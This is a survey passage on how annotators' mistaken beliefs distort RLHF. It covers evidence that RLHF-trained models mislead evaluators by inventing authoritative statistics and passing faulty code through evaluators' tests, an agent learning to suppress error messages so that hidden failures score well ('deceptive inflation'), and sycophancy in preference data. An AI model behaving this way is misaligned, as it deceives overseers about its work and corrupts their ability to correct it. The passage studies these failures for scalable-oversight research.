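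Developers have rarely faced this choice so far. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, training pipelines have not yet widely adopted preferences over multi-turn interactions. Knox and colleagues consider regret the more consistent basis for learning a reward function that an agent would add up over many turns. But the method they know of has to re-estimate the optimal advantages every time the learned reward function changes, and they say that doing this for tasks as complex as those of language models is an open research problem.

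## Modelling what annotators think the AI did

The bootstrapped-return model allows an annotator to be wrong about what follows a clip, but it assumes that she knows what happened in it. This assumption can fail, as it did in an experiment that Amodei, Christiano and Ray described in 2017. An AI system was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand, and evaluators judged its progress from video. As Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, the evaluators sometimes believed that the hand was grasping the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour.

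These evaluators wanted the right thing but misread the clip. A learner that ignores such mistakes will infer that people like to see a hand in front of a ball. Lang and Forré propose interpreting the feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believes happened. If developers know that she thought she saw a grasp, they can infer from her approval that grasping is good, even though the clip contains no grasp.

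### Annotators who approve wrong answers

Annotators can misjudge text for the same reason, even when they can see all of it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse. They trained two small language models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, which was programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced an answer.

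Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the questions. One imitated people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other was trained on general preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming tasks, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The last column below covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

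| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they had not become lazier. The trained models invented statistics and quotations that looked authoritative, and contradicted themselves less often when defending a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought of.

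In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that ordinary RLHF caused this. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models had no way to check whether its answers were correct, so training could improve only its persuasiveness.

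Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, but it did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in their copy of the original set-up. So the new model or the reasoning explains part of the difference. They did not repeat the human study. They examined the programming task only briefly and found that the code had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

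The figures in the table still describe how real people judged these outputs, but they are weak evidence about how often normal training produces such outputs. They better illustrate what happens when the source of the reward cannot detect whether an answer is true. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

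### Annotators who prefer agreement

A false answer is also easier to accept if the annotator already believes it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic model then used these features to predict which answer the annotator had preferred.

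The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, making it about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. In a separate test, people usually, but not reliably, preferred a correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake.

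Later work suggests the effect is less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines that dataset and two others, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers agreed with the user somewhat more on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also reports that Cheng and colleagues found more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets, though the differences were again small.

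An annotator may prefer a response that agrees with the user because she shares the user's mistake or because she likes agreement. Correcting her facts would change her labels only if she shares the mistake.

A model's agreement may also make people less watchful. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. An annotator who sees a model this way has less reason to check what it tells her, and her beliefs about its behaviour may become less accurate as she works with it.

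### Beliefs about a hidden history

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put such mistakes into a preference model. The annotator sees an observation $o$, such as a camera view or a log file, instead of the full history $\xi$ of states the agent passed through. She assigns a probability $B(\xi\mid o)$ to each history that might lie behind the observation. If $G(\xi)$ is the return she would give a history she could see in full, her score for the observation is the average

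$$u(o)=\sum_{\xi}B(\xi\mid o)\,G(\xi)$$

The logistic rule applies to these scores as usual. Her beliefs don't have to be accurate or even reasonable, as long as the probabilities add up to 1.

Standard RLHF ignores $B$ and treats her score as the return of whatever really happened. Suppose that each history always produces the same observation, $O(\xi)$. With unlimited labels, the learner then infers, up to a constant,

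$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi)=\sum_{\xi'}B(\xi'\mid O(\xi))\,G(\xi')$$

This is how good the history looks to the annotator. Training on it produces the agent whose behaviour looks best to her, even if another agent would behave better. Lang and colleagues note that direct preference optimization has the same problem.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics software and the annotator reads the log. If the installation fails, the agent can let the error message appear or suppress it. An empty log could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. Suppose the annotator values a visible failure at −5, a hidden failure at −6 and no attempt at 0, and when she sees an empty log she thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. She then scores the empty log at −3. A hidden failure therefore scores higher than a visible one, although she would rank them the other way round if she knew the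 facts. With these numbers, hiding a failure scores lower than showing it only if she thinks more than five in six empty logs conceal a failure.

An annotator's suspicion can also do harm. In another example, the agent installs a software package that prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can ask for a detailed log, which the annotator would rather not read. If an empty log makes her doubt that the agent did anything, it learns to print the detailed log. If she trusts empty logs, it learns to skip the installation, because skipping always leaves the log empty while an honest attempt sometimes produces an error. No level of trust leads the agent to install the package without printing the detailed log, which is what she wants.

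### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues prove that these two kinds of failure cover every case. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the annotator overestimates an agent's returns, counting histories she underestimates as zero. Let $E^-$ be the average underestimate, counted in the same way. For any policy $\pi$, the return that appears to her, $J_{\text{obs}}$, is related to the true expected return $J$ by

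$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)$$

A policy that looks best but isn't has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than an optimal policy that doesn't look best. Its $E^+-E^-$ must therefore be higher, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

They call it deceptive inflation when a policy increases overestimation and looks better than the alternative. The agent need not intend to fool anyone, since training favours any false impression that raises the score. They call it overjustification when a policy reduces underestimation but lowers the true return. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

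The theorem assumes that observations contain no random noise, and it doesn't give the size of the loss. It also compares the trained agent with the best possible one, so it doesn't imply that training made the agent worse.

The annotator could avoid both failures if she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about the environment. Her expectation would then be right on average even if she saw nothing. Lang and colleagues dismiss this as unrealistic, and training makes it harder. An annotator may start with an accurate estimate of how often an empty log hides a failure, but that estimate becomes too low once her labels have taught the agent to suppress errors.

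### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

Suppose instead that developers know $B$ and use it to interpret the labels. They can then rule out any return function that would have led the annotator to different choices. But they can't distinguish $G$ from $G+G'$ if $G'$ averages to zero under every belief she forms:

$$\sum_\xi B(\xi\mid o)\,G'(\xi)=0\quad\text{for every observation }o$$

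Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean the set of such functions that some reward function could produce. An added constant also goes undetected, but it doesn't affect which policy is best.

The graphics-software example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent chose to suppress errors, so the labels depend only on a weighted average of the rewards for the two cases. A learner could assign an enormous reward to success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low one to success with errors visible. This reward function would match every label and still train the agent to hide its failures. The quiet-installation example doesn't have this ambiguity, because of its possible observations and the structure of its rewards.

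Lang and colleagues ran both examples with simulated annotators, using two settings for each. Ordinary RLHF failed all four times. A learner that used the annotator's true beliefs found the best policy three times and failed once because of ambiguity. One of its successes was luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain there too. Lang and colleagues also constructed a case in which some return functions consistent with the labels lead to worse policies than ignoring the annotator's beliefs. Knowing the beliefs therefore doesn't guarantee safety unless the ambiguity disappears or the learner has a good way to choose among the return functions that fit the labels.

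The larger practical difficulty is specifying $B$. A log with thousands of lines could have come from so many histories that no annotator assigns a probability to each. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling her expectations about the few features of a history that matter to her.

### From histories to features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. A feature is a high-level property that a person might care about, such as whether a story is scary or a program is valid. Their human belief model has four parts.

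1. A list of features.
2. The true strength $\lambda_i(\xi)$ of each feature $i$ in each history $\xi$.
3. The strength $\epsilon_i(o)$ that the annotator believes each feature to have when she sees observation $o$.
4. Any restrictions that developers already know on how she values the features.

The unknown quantity is $R_i$, the value she places on each feature. The true return of a history and her rating of an observation are both weighted sums that use these values:

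$$G(\xi)=\sum_i\lambda_i(\xi)R_i,\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_i\epsilon_i(o)R_i$$

The two sums can differ because she couldn't see something or because she didn't understand what she saw. For example, she may see every line of a false mathematical proof and still believe it is correct. The earlier probability model is a special case in which the features are individual steps of the history and each feature's believed strength is how often she expects that step to have occurred.

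Lang and Forré assume for simplicity that annotators give numerical ratings, and cover comparisons in an appendix. To decode the ratings, the learner first looks for values $R$ that reproduce them when combined with the believed strengths. It then combines those values with the true strengths to calculate the return of what the agent really did.

### The robot hand with two features

Suppose only two features matter in the robot-hand case, "grasped" and "in front of the ball". The annotator values a grasp at 1 and a hand in front of the ball at 0, but the developers don't know this. The true strengths are (0, 1) when the hand hovers in front of the ball and (1, 0) when it holds the ball.

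A single camera films the hand from an angle at which both situations look like a grasp. The annotator always believes (1, 0) and gives a rating of 1, so the developers have one equation:

$$1\times R_{\text{grasped}}+0\times R_{\text{front}}=1$$

They can conclude that a grasp is worth 1, even if every clip they showed her was of a hovering hand. But $R_{\text{front}}$ no longer appears in the equation, so it could be 0, 100 or −100 without changing any rating. A learner that happened to choose 100 would train the hand to hover.

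The developers now add a camera at the side. It shows the gap between hand and ball, so the annotator correctly believes (0, 1) and gives the hovering hand a rating of 0:

$$0\times R_{\text{grasped}}+1\times R_{\text{front}}=0$$

The learner now has both values. The annotator still misreads every clip from the first camera that shows a hovering hand, but those ratings do no harm because the learner treats them as ratings of grasping.

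A naive learner attributes each rating to what actually happened. With only the first camera, it gives hovering and grasping the same value of 1, so the agent has no reason to attempt the harder task. If half the clips of a hovering hand come from each camera, the learner receives ratings of 1 and 0 for the same behaviour and estimates its value as 0.5. Grasping now has the higher value, but an agent that succeeds in only 40% of its attempts, and gets no reward for the rest, still does better by hovering. More clips from the side would gradually reduce the error, whereas a learner that accounts for her beliefs needs only one rating of a side clip if ratings contain no noise.

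Comparisons make the first camera even less informative. All its clips look like grasps, so an annotator comparing two of them is equally likely to prefer either. Comparing a clip from the first camera with a side view of a hovering hand reveals the difference between the two values, which is enough for the agent to learn to grasp.

### Ambiguity and completeness

Lang and Forré's general rule follows the same reasoning. Some changes to $R$ are consistent with the known restrictions and leave all the ratings the same. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the true returns that these produce. With one camera, changing $R_{\text{front}}$ affects the return of every history in which the hand hovers without affecting any rating, so the ambiguity is not zero.

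They call a belief model complete when the ambiguity is zero. Their Theorem 2.11 gives a sufficient condition, which is also necessary if the developers know nothing about $R$ in advance. It must be possible to write the true strengths of every history as a weighted sum of strengths that the annotator believes she sees:

$$\lambda(\xi)=\sum_o Z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o)$$

The weights $Z_{\xi o}$ may be negative. Since returns and ratings use the same $R$, the true return of $\xi$ is then a sum of her ratings with these same weights. With the first camera alone, her belief is always (1, 0), and no multiple of that gives (0, 1). With both cameras, a weighted sum of her beliefs can give any pair of strengths.

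Completeness therefore doesn't require the annotator to understand everything, but she must sometimes recognise each kind of problem, in a clear enough variety of cases, and the developers must know when she does. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator reviews code and overlooks a security flaw in an otherwise valid program. If she never notices such flaws, her ratings are consistent with a return function that rewards them. If she notices one in another valid program, the learner can use that program's rating to correct her mistake about the first.

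Prior knowledge can replace some of the missing observations. If the developers already knew that a hand in front of the ball was worth nothing in itself, they wouldn't need the side camera. Lang and Forré give the example of a story writer who has never seen how a child reacts to scary stories but knows that children who like them dislike moral lessons exactly as much. The writer can then infer how much the child values scariness from the child's ratings of moral lessons. This works only if the assumption about the child's values is true, and the writer may not be able to tell that from the child's ratings alone.

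Knowing roughly what the annotator believes can also be enough. Lang and colleagues prove, for their probability model, that if there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How small they must be depends on how differently she interprets the observations. Suppose that neither camera is clear, and that her beliefs in grasping and hovering are (0.8, 0.2) for one camera and (0.7, 0.3) for the other. Her ratings are 0.8 and 0.7, which give the correct values of 1 for grasping and 0 for hovering. If the developers mistake the second belief for (0.75, 0.25), they infer that grasping is worth 1.2 and hovering −0.8. An error of 0.05 in the assumed beliefs causes an error of 0.8 in the value of hovering, because the annotator forms nearly the same belief from both cameras.

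### Replacing the true model with one that covers it

Nobody has a complete list of the features that an annotator cares about, let alone how much of each she believes is in every clip. Developers also can't infer her beliefs and values together from the same labels without further assumptions. Lang and Forré therefore ask whether developers could use a belief model that is easier to build.

They say one model covers another if it can reproduce everything the other can represent. For each way the annotator might value her own features, there must be a way to value the substitute features that gives the same return for every history and the same rating for every observation. The returns must match as well as the ratings, because a model could match the ratings while giving the wrong returns to the behaviour behind them.

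Suppose the developers' software records whether the ball moves with the hand and whether the hand is near the ball. A grasp has strengths (1, 1) on these features, and a hovering hand has (0, 1). The annotator thinks in terms of two different features, which can be calculated from the software's. "Grasped" equals the first feature, and "in front of the ball" equals the second minus the first. For the first camera, the developers must use (1, 1), since she believes she sees a grasp. The ratings from the two cameras then imply a value of 1 for the ball moving with the hand and 0 for the hand being near it. These values give the correct returns of 1 for a grasp and 0 for hovering.

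Lang and Forré's Theorem 3.5 generalises this. A model covers the annotator's if the same linear conversion, one that only adds and subtracts multiples of features, turns its true strengths into her true strengths and its believed strengths into her believed strengths. The conversion has to exist, but the developers don't have to know it. If they had entered (0, 1) for the first camera because the hand was really hovering, no single conversion would have worked for both, and they would have been back to naive decoding.

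A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the annotator's own model, because it may distinguish things that she does not. If the covering model still has no ambiguity, any values that reproduce her ratings also give the true returns (Theorem 3.2), so developers could decode her feedback without knowing her actual features.

Lang and Forré test the mathematics on a grid of four cells with a hand, a button and an observer who sees only from below. The observer cares about the relative positions of the hand and button, not the direction they face. A substitute model that treats every position separately covers the observer's model, but leaves ambiguity if it can assign different values to mirror images. Requiring mirror images to have the same value removes the ambiguity and still covers the observer's model. So extra features make the observer's model easier to cover but can leave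 more ambiguity, and true restrictions on the values can compensate.

### Building the model from a neural network

A substitute needs features rich enough to express whatever annotators care about. Lang and Forré suggest taking them from the activations of a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes internally from its input. Researchers have found that simple linear calculations can recover many human concepts from these numbers. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on activations, learn to convert them linearly into features that people can often interpret. This conversion resembles the one that the covering theorem requires.

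The proposal has three steps.

1. Give a network the observations that annotators saw, in a form that leads its activations to reflect what they believed. Fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sums predict their ratings.
2. Give a capable network the full histories, and apply the same weights to its activations to calculate returns.
3. Train the agent on those returns.

The first step is the most speculative, because the network must reproduce the annotators' oversights. Lang and Forré offer three ideas. If the annotators lack information they would understand, developers could use the same network and give it only what the annotators saw. For the robot hand, this means fitting the reward model to camera footage instead of the simulator's exact record of positions, and then applying it to the exact record. This is ordinary RLHF with a different input during fitting.

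The other two ideas are for annotators who lack understanding. Developers could instruct the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or train it further to do so. They could also use an earlier version of the network, saved partway through its training, in the hope that its blind spots match people's. Lang and Forré point out that instructions might not work, because networks sometimes produce a false statement while their activations still distinguish true from false. A network could therefore imitate an annotator's mistaken answer without representing the mistake in the activations that the method uses. An earlier version's mistakes might also differ from people's, since it could misunderstand easy things that people notice and understand things that they don't.

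Lang and Forré present no experiments on the proposal. They suggest starting with simulated annotators whose features and beliefs are known, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity and check the method's predictions. Researchers could also test the first step alone by using a sparse autoencoder to see whether a network instructed to think like an evaluator loses the features that evaluators overlook.

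The theory assumes that a covering model is exact, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work. It also assumes that people value features independently, so that a grasp is worth the same whether or not the hand is crushing the ball. Finally, comparisons leave a constant undetermined. This is harmless if the strengths always add up to the same total, as they do for the two-feature hand, but network activations usually don't.

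The hardest requirement is that the network that reads the full histories must represent whether a proof is correct, even when no human evaluator could check it. Lang and Forré assume that very capable future systems will meet this condition. These systems would also have to represent each annotator's mistakes accurately enough for the same weights to work on both sets of activations. Greater capability makes a system more likely to represent whether the proof is correct, but does not by itself ensure that it represents annotators' mistakes this accurately.

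## Testing a belief model on real annotators

Researchers program simulated annotators to follow a preference model. They have two main ways to test whether real annotators follow one too. They can fit several models to the same human labels and see which one predicts the labels best and trains the best agent. Or they can change the beliefs of randomly chosen annotators and see whether the labels change.

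Comparing models shows developers which formula best predicts labels, but not why. If a model with a term for future reward predicts labels well, annotators may be estimating future reward, or they may simply like clips that end near the goal. In many tasks, both lead to the same choice. The comparison also works best when researchers already know what annotators want. If they have to infer the rewards too, a wrong model can often fit the labels with wrong rewards, as the regret model did by inferring a dislike of winning from labels that reflected doubt about an agent. Researchers can avoid this by telling participants what to want.

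A randomised experiment can show that an intervention changed annotators' labels. But a video meant to change one belief may also change a viewer's mood or attention, and either could affect the labels. A difference between groups also doesn't show which formula annotators use, or how much the belief affects ordinary labelling.

### A delivery van and fifty annotators

Knox and colleagues compared models in their 2022 paper, using people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants judged clips of a delivery van moving on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A cell may also hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep loses $50, and either one ends the run. The researchers designed the task so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work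 out. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that annotators recognise optimal behaviour.

Participants first drove the van on practice maps that taught them the rules and the dollar values, and then twice on the map used in the test. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or answer "can't tell". The researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis.

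The study excluded 58 of its 143 participants because they scored too low on a quiz about the rules, and another 35 because they had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. The results therefore describe people who had learned the task well, and annotators in general may not learn their tasks as well.

Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with a correlation of at least 0.3, which is evidence against the partial-return model. Knox and colleagues then fitted each model to some of the labels and measured how well it predicted the rest. Since they knew the true rewards, they had to fit only the scale of the rewards, which plays the same role as the temperature.

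| Preference model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted mix | 0.548 | 58% |

The loss is the average negative log probability that the model assigned to the annotator's choices, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of those probabilities.

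Regret predicts annotators' choices better than partial return does, but neither predicts individual choices well. This is partly because "equal" counts as half a choice for each clip, and no model can predict such an answer better than a coin toss. The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but probably makes the gap between them larger than it would be for clips chosen at random. Adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, made no difference to the fit.

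The weighted mix separately weights the value of the clip's first state, the reward inside the clip, and the value of its last state. The partial-return model corresponds to weights of 0, 1 and 0, and the regret model to −1, 1 and 1. The best-fitting weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. So people gave what could follow a clip almost as much weight as what happened in it, but gave the van's starting state only about half the weight it has in the regret model. Their weights were roughly midway between those of the regret model and those of a bootstrapped return that assumes perfect play after the clip.

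The wording of the question may have influenced this result. In his slides, Knox phrases the question as "Which shows better behavior?", which invites people to judge decisions. An annotator asked which clip she would rather see happen might ignore the start state.

These results are good evidence that annotators think about the future, but they provide little evidence of what annotators expect from the agent. Knox and colleagues calculated every value for a perfect driver, and their quiz tested whether participants knew the rules, not how well they expected the van to drive. To help settle this, a researcher could recalculate the values for a driver who makes a random move some fraction of the time, and find the fraction that best fits the published labels. A fraction well above zero would favour the belief-based model but wouldn't prove it, because an annotator who cares less about later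 rewards might produce similar labels.

### What the trained policies add

Knox and colleagues also used the human labels to learn reward functions, computed the best policy for each, and scored the policies by the true rewards. A random policy scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. With training sets of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually scored slightly higher. When each model learned from all the labels, the two reward functions did about equally well on 100 new maps.

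In simulations, each model learned best from labels that followed it, so a good policy learned from human labels is some evidence that the model describes people. But a bad policy can have causes other than a wrong model. Knox and colleagues first collected 1,437 labels. With these, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial-return model scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. They then collected more labels to help the partial-return model, including labels for pairs in which the van finishes its run at different times. When they removed only these pairs, the partial-return model's score fell back to −12.7.

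The partial-return learner scored very poorly because its model leaves a constant undetermined, which clips that continue past the end of a run help to fix. It also did worse without such clips when simulated annotators followed the partial-return model, so its poor score is weak evidence of how people judge. A test of policies measures the whole training method, including the choice of clips, which is useful to a developer choosing a method. But the fit to the labels is better evidence of what annotators were thinking.

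### A crash video before labelling

Dandekar and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on capability beliefs with a simulated self-driving car. They chose driving because most people already understand its rules and trade-offs. One group of participants watched a video in which the car obeyed traffic laws, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another group watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. Both videos began in the same situation, and viewers then wrote down which skills the car should learn to drive better. A control group watched no video.

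Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, and both clips in a pair followed the same route for the same length of time. In each pair, one clip showed a faster manoeuvre that could end badly if the car made a mistake during it or afterwards, and the other showed slower driving with more room for error. In one pair, for example, the car either overtakes a slow driver and nears the end of a bridge, or stays behind him and only reaches the start of the bridge. Participants marked their preference on a graded scale, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

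Dandekar and colleagues told participants in the instructions that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. They chose this wording so that people would think about how a learning agent might behave, and not just rate the clips. The effect could be smaller in projects where annotators are simply asked which clip is better.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. Passing required a strong preference for normal driving over both hitting a guardrail and running a red light, with extreme confidence reported in both answers. This left 46 people in the safe-video group and 50 in each of the other two, so the researchers randomly removed four people from each larger group to leave 46 in all three. They then averaged each person's answers, using only those the person was extremely confident about.

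A Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares groups by ranking everyone's scores, gave a p-value of 0.033, so differences this large would be unlikely if the videos had no effect. The researchers then compared each pair of groups, using a strict correction for the three comparisons.

| Groups compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Crash video and safe video | 0.015 |
| Crash video and no video | 0.229 |
| Safe video and no video | 0.847 |

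People who had watched the crash had a stronger preference for the cautious clips than people who had watched the safe video. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues describe as small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, ignoring ties, the person who saw the crash has the more cautious average about 66% of the time.

Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment can't show whether the crash video made people more cautious, the safe video made them bolder, or both. If the control group lies midway between the other two, its difference from each is half the difference between them, and detecting it equally reliably would take about four times as many people.

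### Filtering and averaging the answers

The attention checks came after the videos, so the videos may have affected who passed. For example, someone who has just watched a crash may find a red-light violation more alarming and report extreme confidence more readily. Dandekar and colleagues don't give the group sizes before filtering, so readers can't compare the pass rates. Discarding people to make the groups equal was also unnecessary, because the Kruskal-Wallis test works with unequal groups.

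Keeping only extremely confident answers creates a similar problem. Suppose every participant prefers the cautious clip in eight pairs and the fast clip in seven, whichever video they saw. If the crash video makes its viewers less sure of their seven fast choices, the filter removes some of those choices. The group's average then moves towards caution, although nobody's preferences have changed.

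Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter as quality control. In their experience with online platforms, low confidence often means that a participant has rushed or lost interest, especially when each answer requires watching two videos. That is a reason to discard the least confident answers, but even a careful participant may well be only fairly sure, because these pairs involve a trade-off between speed and safety. Results for all the answers would show how much the finding depends on the filter.

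The averaging is better justified, because one person's answers are likely to resemble each other and treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. Dandekar and colleagues considered a regression that models every answer while allowing for differences between people. They rejected it because it assumes that a video shifts answers equally at every point on the scale, and because they thought 46 people per group were too few to fit it reliably. They accept that averaging loses some information.

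After the confidence filter, however, different people's averages may cover different pairs. One person's average might come from three clips of overtaking and another's from a dozen varied manoeuvres. A permutation test could use all the answers without assuming anything about the scale. The researchers would randomly reassign people to groups thousands of times and count how often the reassigned groups differed by at least as much as the real ones.

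Dandekar and colleagues also argue that their analysis is conservative, because the correction for multiple comparisons is strict and the Kruskal-Wallis test makes few assumptions. They expect a less conservative analysis to strengthen the result. But the correction only limits false positives from comparing several groups, and can't remove any bias the filters may have introduced.

### Whether beliefs caused the difference

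The evidence that the videos changed beliefs comes from participants' written answers about which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 rated the safety concerns in each answer on a scale from 1 to 10, and the ratings were lower in the crash group. Dandekar and colleagues say they used a language model because such models rate sentiment more consistently than people do, and that GPT-4 was the strongest available at the time.

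Consistent ratings can still measure the wrong thing. An annotator who has just watched a car crash is likely to write that the car should learn not to crash, even if she expects training to solve the problem. The belief-based model depends on how she expects the car to drive after training, which the question didn't cover.

Dandekar and colleagues describe a causal chain in which the videos changed beliefs, which then affected preferences. Random assignment shows that the videos affected both the ratings and the preferences, but not that one affected the other, because the videos could have affected each separately. The researchers could check whether people with lower ratings also made more cautious choices within each group. Even if they did, the reason might be that generally anxious people both give lower ratings and choose more cautiously.

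The crash video may also have drawn participants' attention to danger. Someone who has just watched a crash may prefer cautious driving even from a skilled driver. Other participants may have guessed from the video that the researchers wanted cautious answers. Dandekar and colleagues reply that they asked about this car's capabilities, not the risks of driving in general. This helps interpret the written answers, but it doesn't rule out either explanation of the preferences.

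Participants also reported whether they would ride in a self-driving car, and the crash group had the most people who would not. If they answered after watching the video, this suggests that the video reduced their trust in self-driving cars. If they answered before, the groups may have differed from the start.

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that what annotators see of an agent beforehand can affect their labels. It gives weaker evidence that their beliefs about the agent's capabilities cause this effect, because fear, guesses about the purpose of the study, and the filters could each have produced some of the difference.

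### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment could show every participant the same crash. The researchers would tell half of them that they are about to train the car in the video, and the other half that the video shows a discontinued car with different software. Fear should affect both groups equally, but beliefs about the car's capability should make people more cautious only if they think they are training the car that crashed.

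The clips could also separate how much skill a manoeuvre requires from how dangerous it looks. In one clip, the car slowly reverses into a tight parking space outside a shop. In the other, it takes a fast road to an open car park. Participants who doubt the car's steering should prefer the open car park despite the higher speed, while those who are only nervous about crashes should prefer the slow manoeuvre. This would also make it harder for participants to guess which answer the researchers want.

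Participants would take the attention checks before the video, and the main analysis would include all their answers. After labelling, they would estimate how often, in 100 attempts, the trained car would complete each manoeuvre without a mistake. The researchers would also tell them how much a crash and a late arrival each cost, as Knox and colleagues did with the van.

If the researchers knew the costs, they could combine the experiment with a comparison of models. They could fit the belief-based model to each group's labels and infer how often that group expects the car to fail. If the inferred failure rates matched the rates annotators stated, and both were higher among people who thought they were training the crashed car, the result would be hard to explain without beliefs about the car's capability.

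### Beliefs about training and the learner

Annotators' beliefs about how their labels will be used also seem to affect the labels they give. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025), which found that people often change their answers when they think the answers will shape a learning system. Some override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they want it to follow, like an annotator who laughs at a rude joke but votes it down.

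This finding complicates both tests above. Someone who thinks of her label as a lesson may choose the cautious clip because she wants the car to learn caution, not because she thinks it drives badly. The driving experiment's instructions encouraged everyone to think about improving the car, so this motive can't easily explain the difference between the groups, but it could still have affected how cautious participants were overall. An experiment could measure its effect by telling only some participants that the car will learn from their answers.

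MacGlashan and colleagues reported in 2017 that whether people gave positive or negative feedback on a learner's decisions also depended on the learner's current policy. One would expect this if people judge an action by whether it is an improvement. A parent may praise a toddler for a wobbly step but wouldn't praise an older child for it.

The result supports the general idea behind belief-based preferences, but it concerns the agent's present behaviour, while the belief-based model uses the annotator's estimate of how the agent will behave after training. The result also concerns feedback on single actions. When annotators instead compare two clips that start in the same state, a low opinion of the agent affects their choice only by changing what they expect to happen after each clip.

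If comparisons depend on the current policy in this way, labels from different stages of training don't mean quite the same thing. An annotator might reject overtaking in the first week because the car swerves, then accept it in the tenth because her opinion of the car has improved. Her goals haven't changed, but a developer who pools these labels would see her as inconsistent. Developers could check for this by recording which version of the agent she had been watching before she gave each label.

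### Tired or distressed annotators

Annotators' labels may also change because the work affects them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress changes what annotators reward. They predict, for example, that stressed annotators will favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, especially in conversations about distress or loneliness.

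They show with a calculation how such an effect could survive training. Suppose strained annotators produce a fifth of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two answers. This raises the overall probability of choosing that answer by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%, and the reward model adds 0.12 to its reward. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, this extra reward makes the comforting answer about 3.3 times as likely relative to the other after ideal training.

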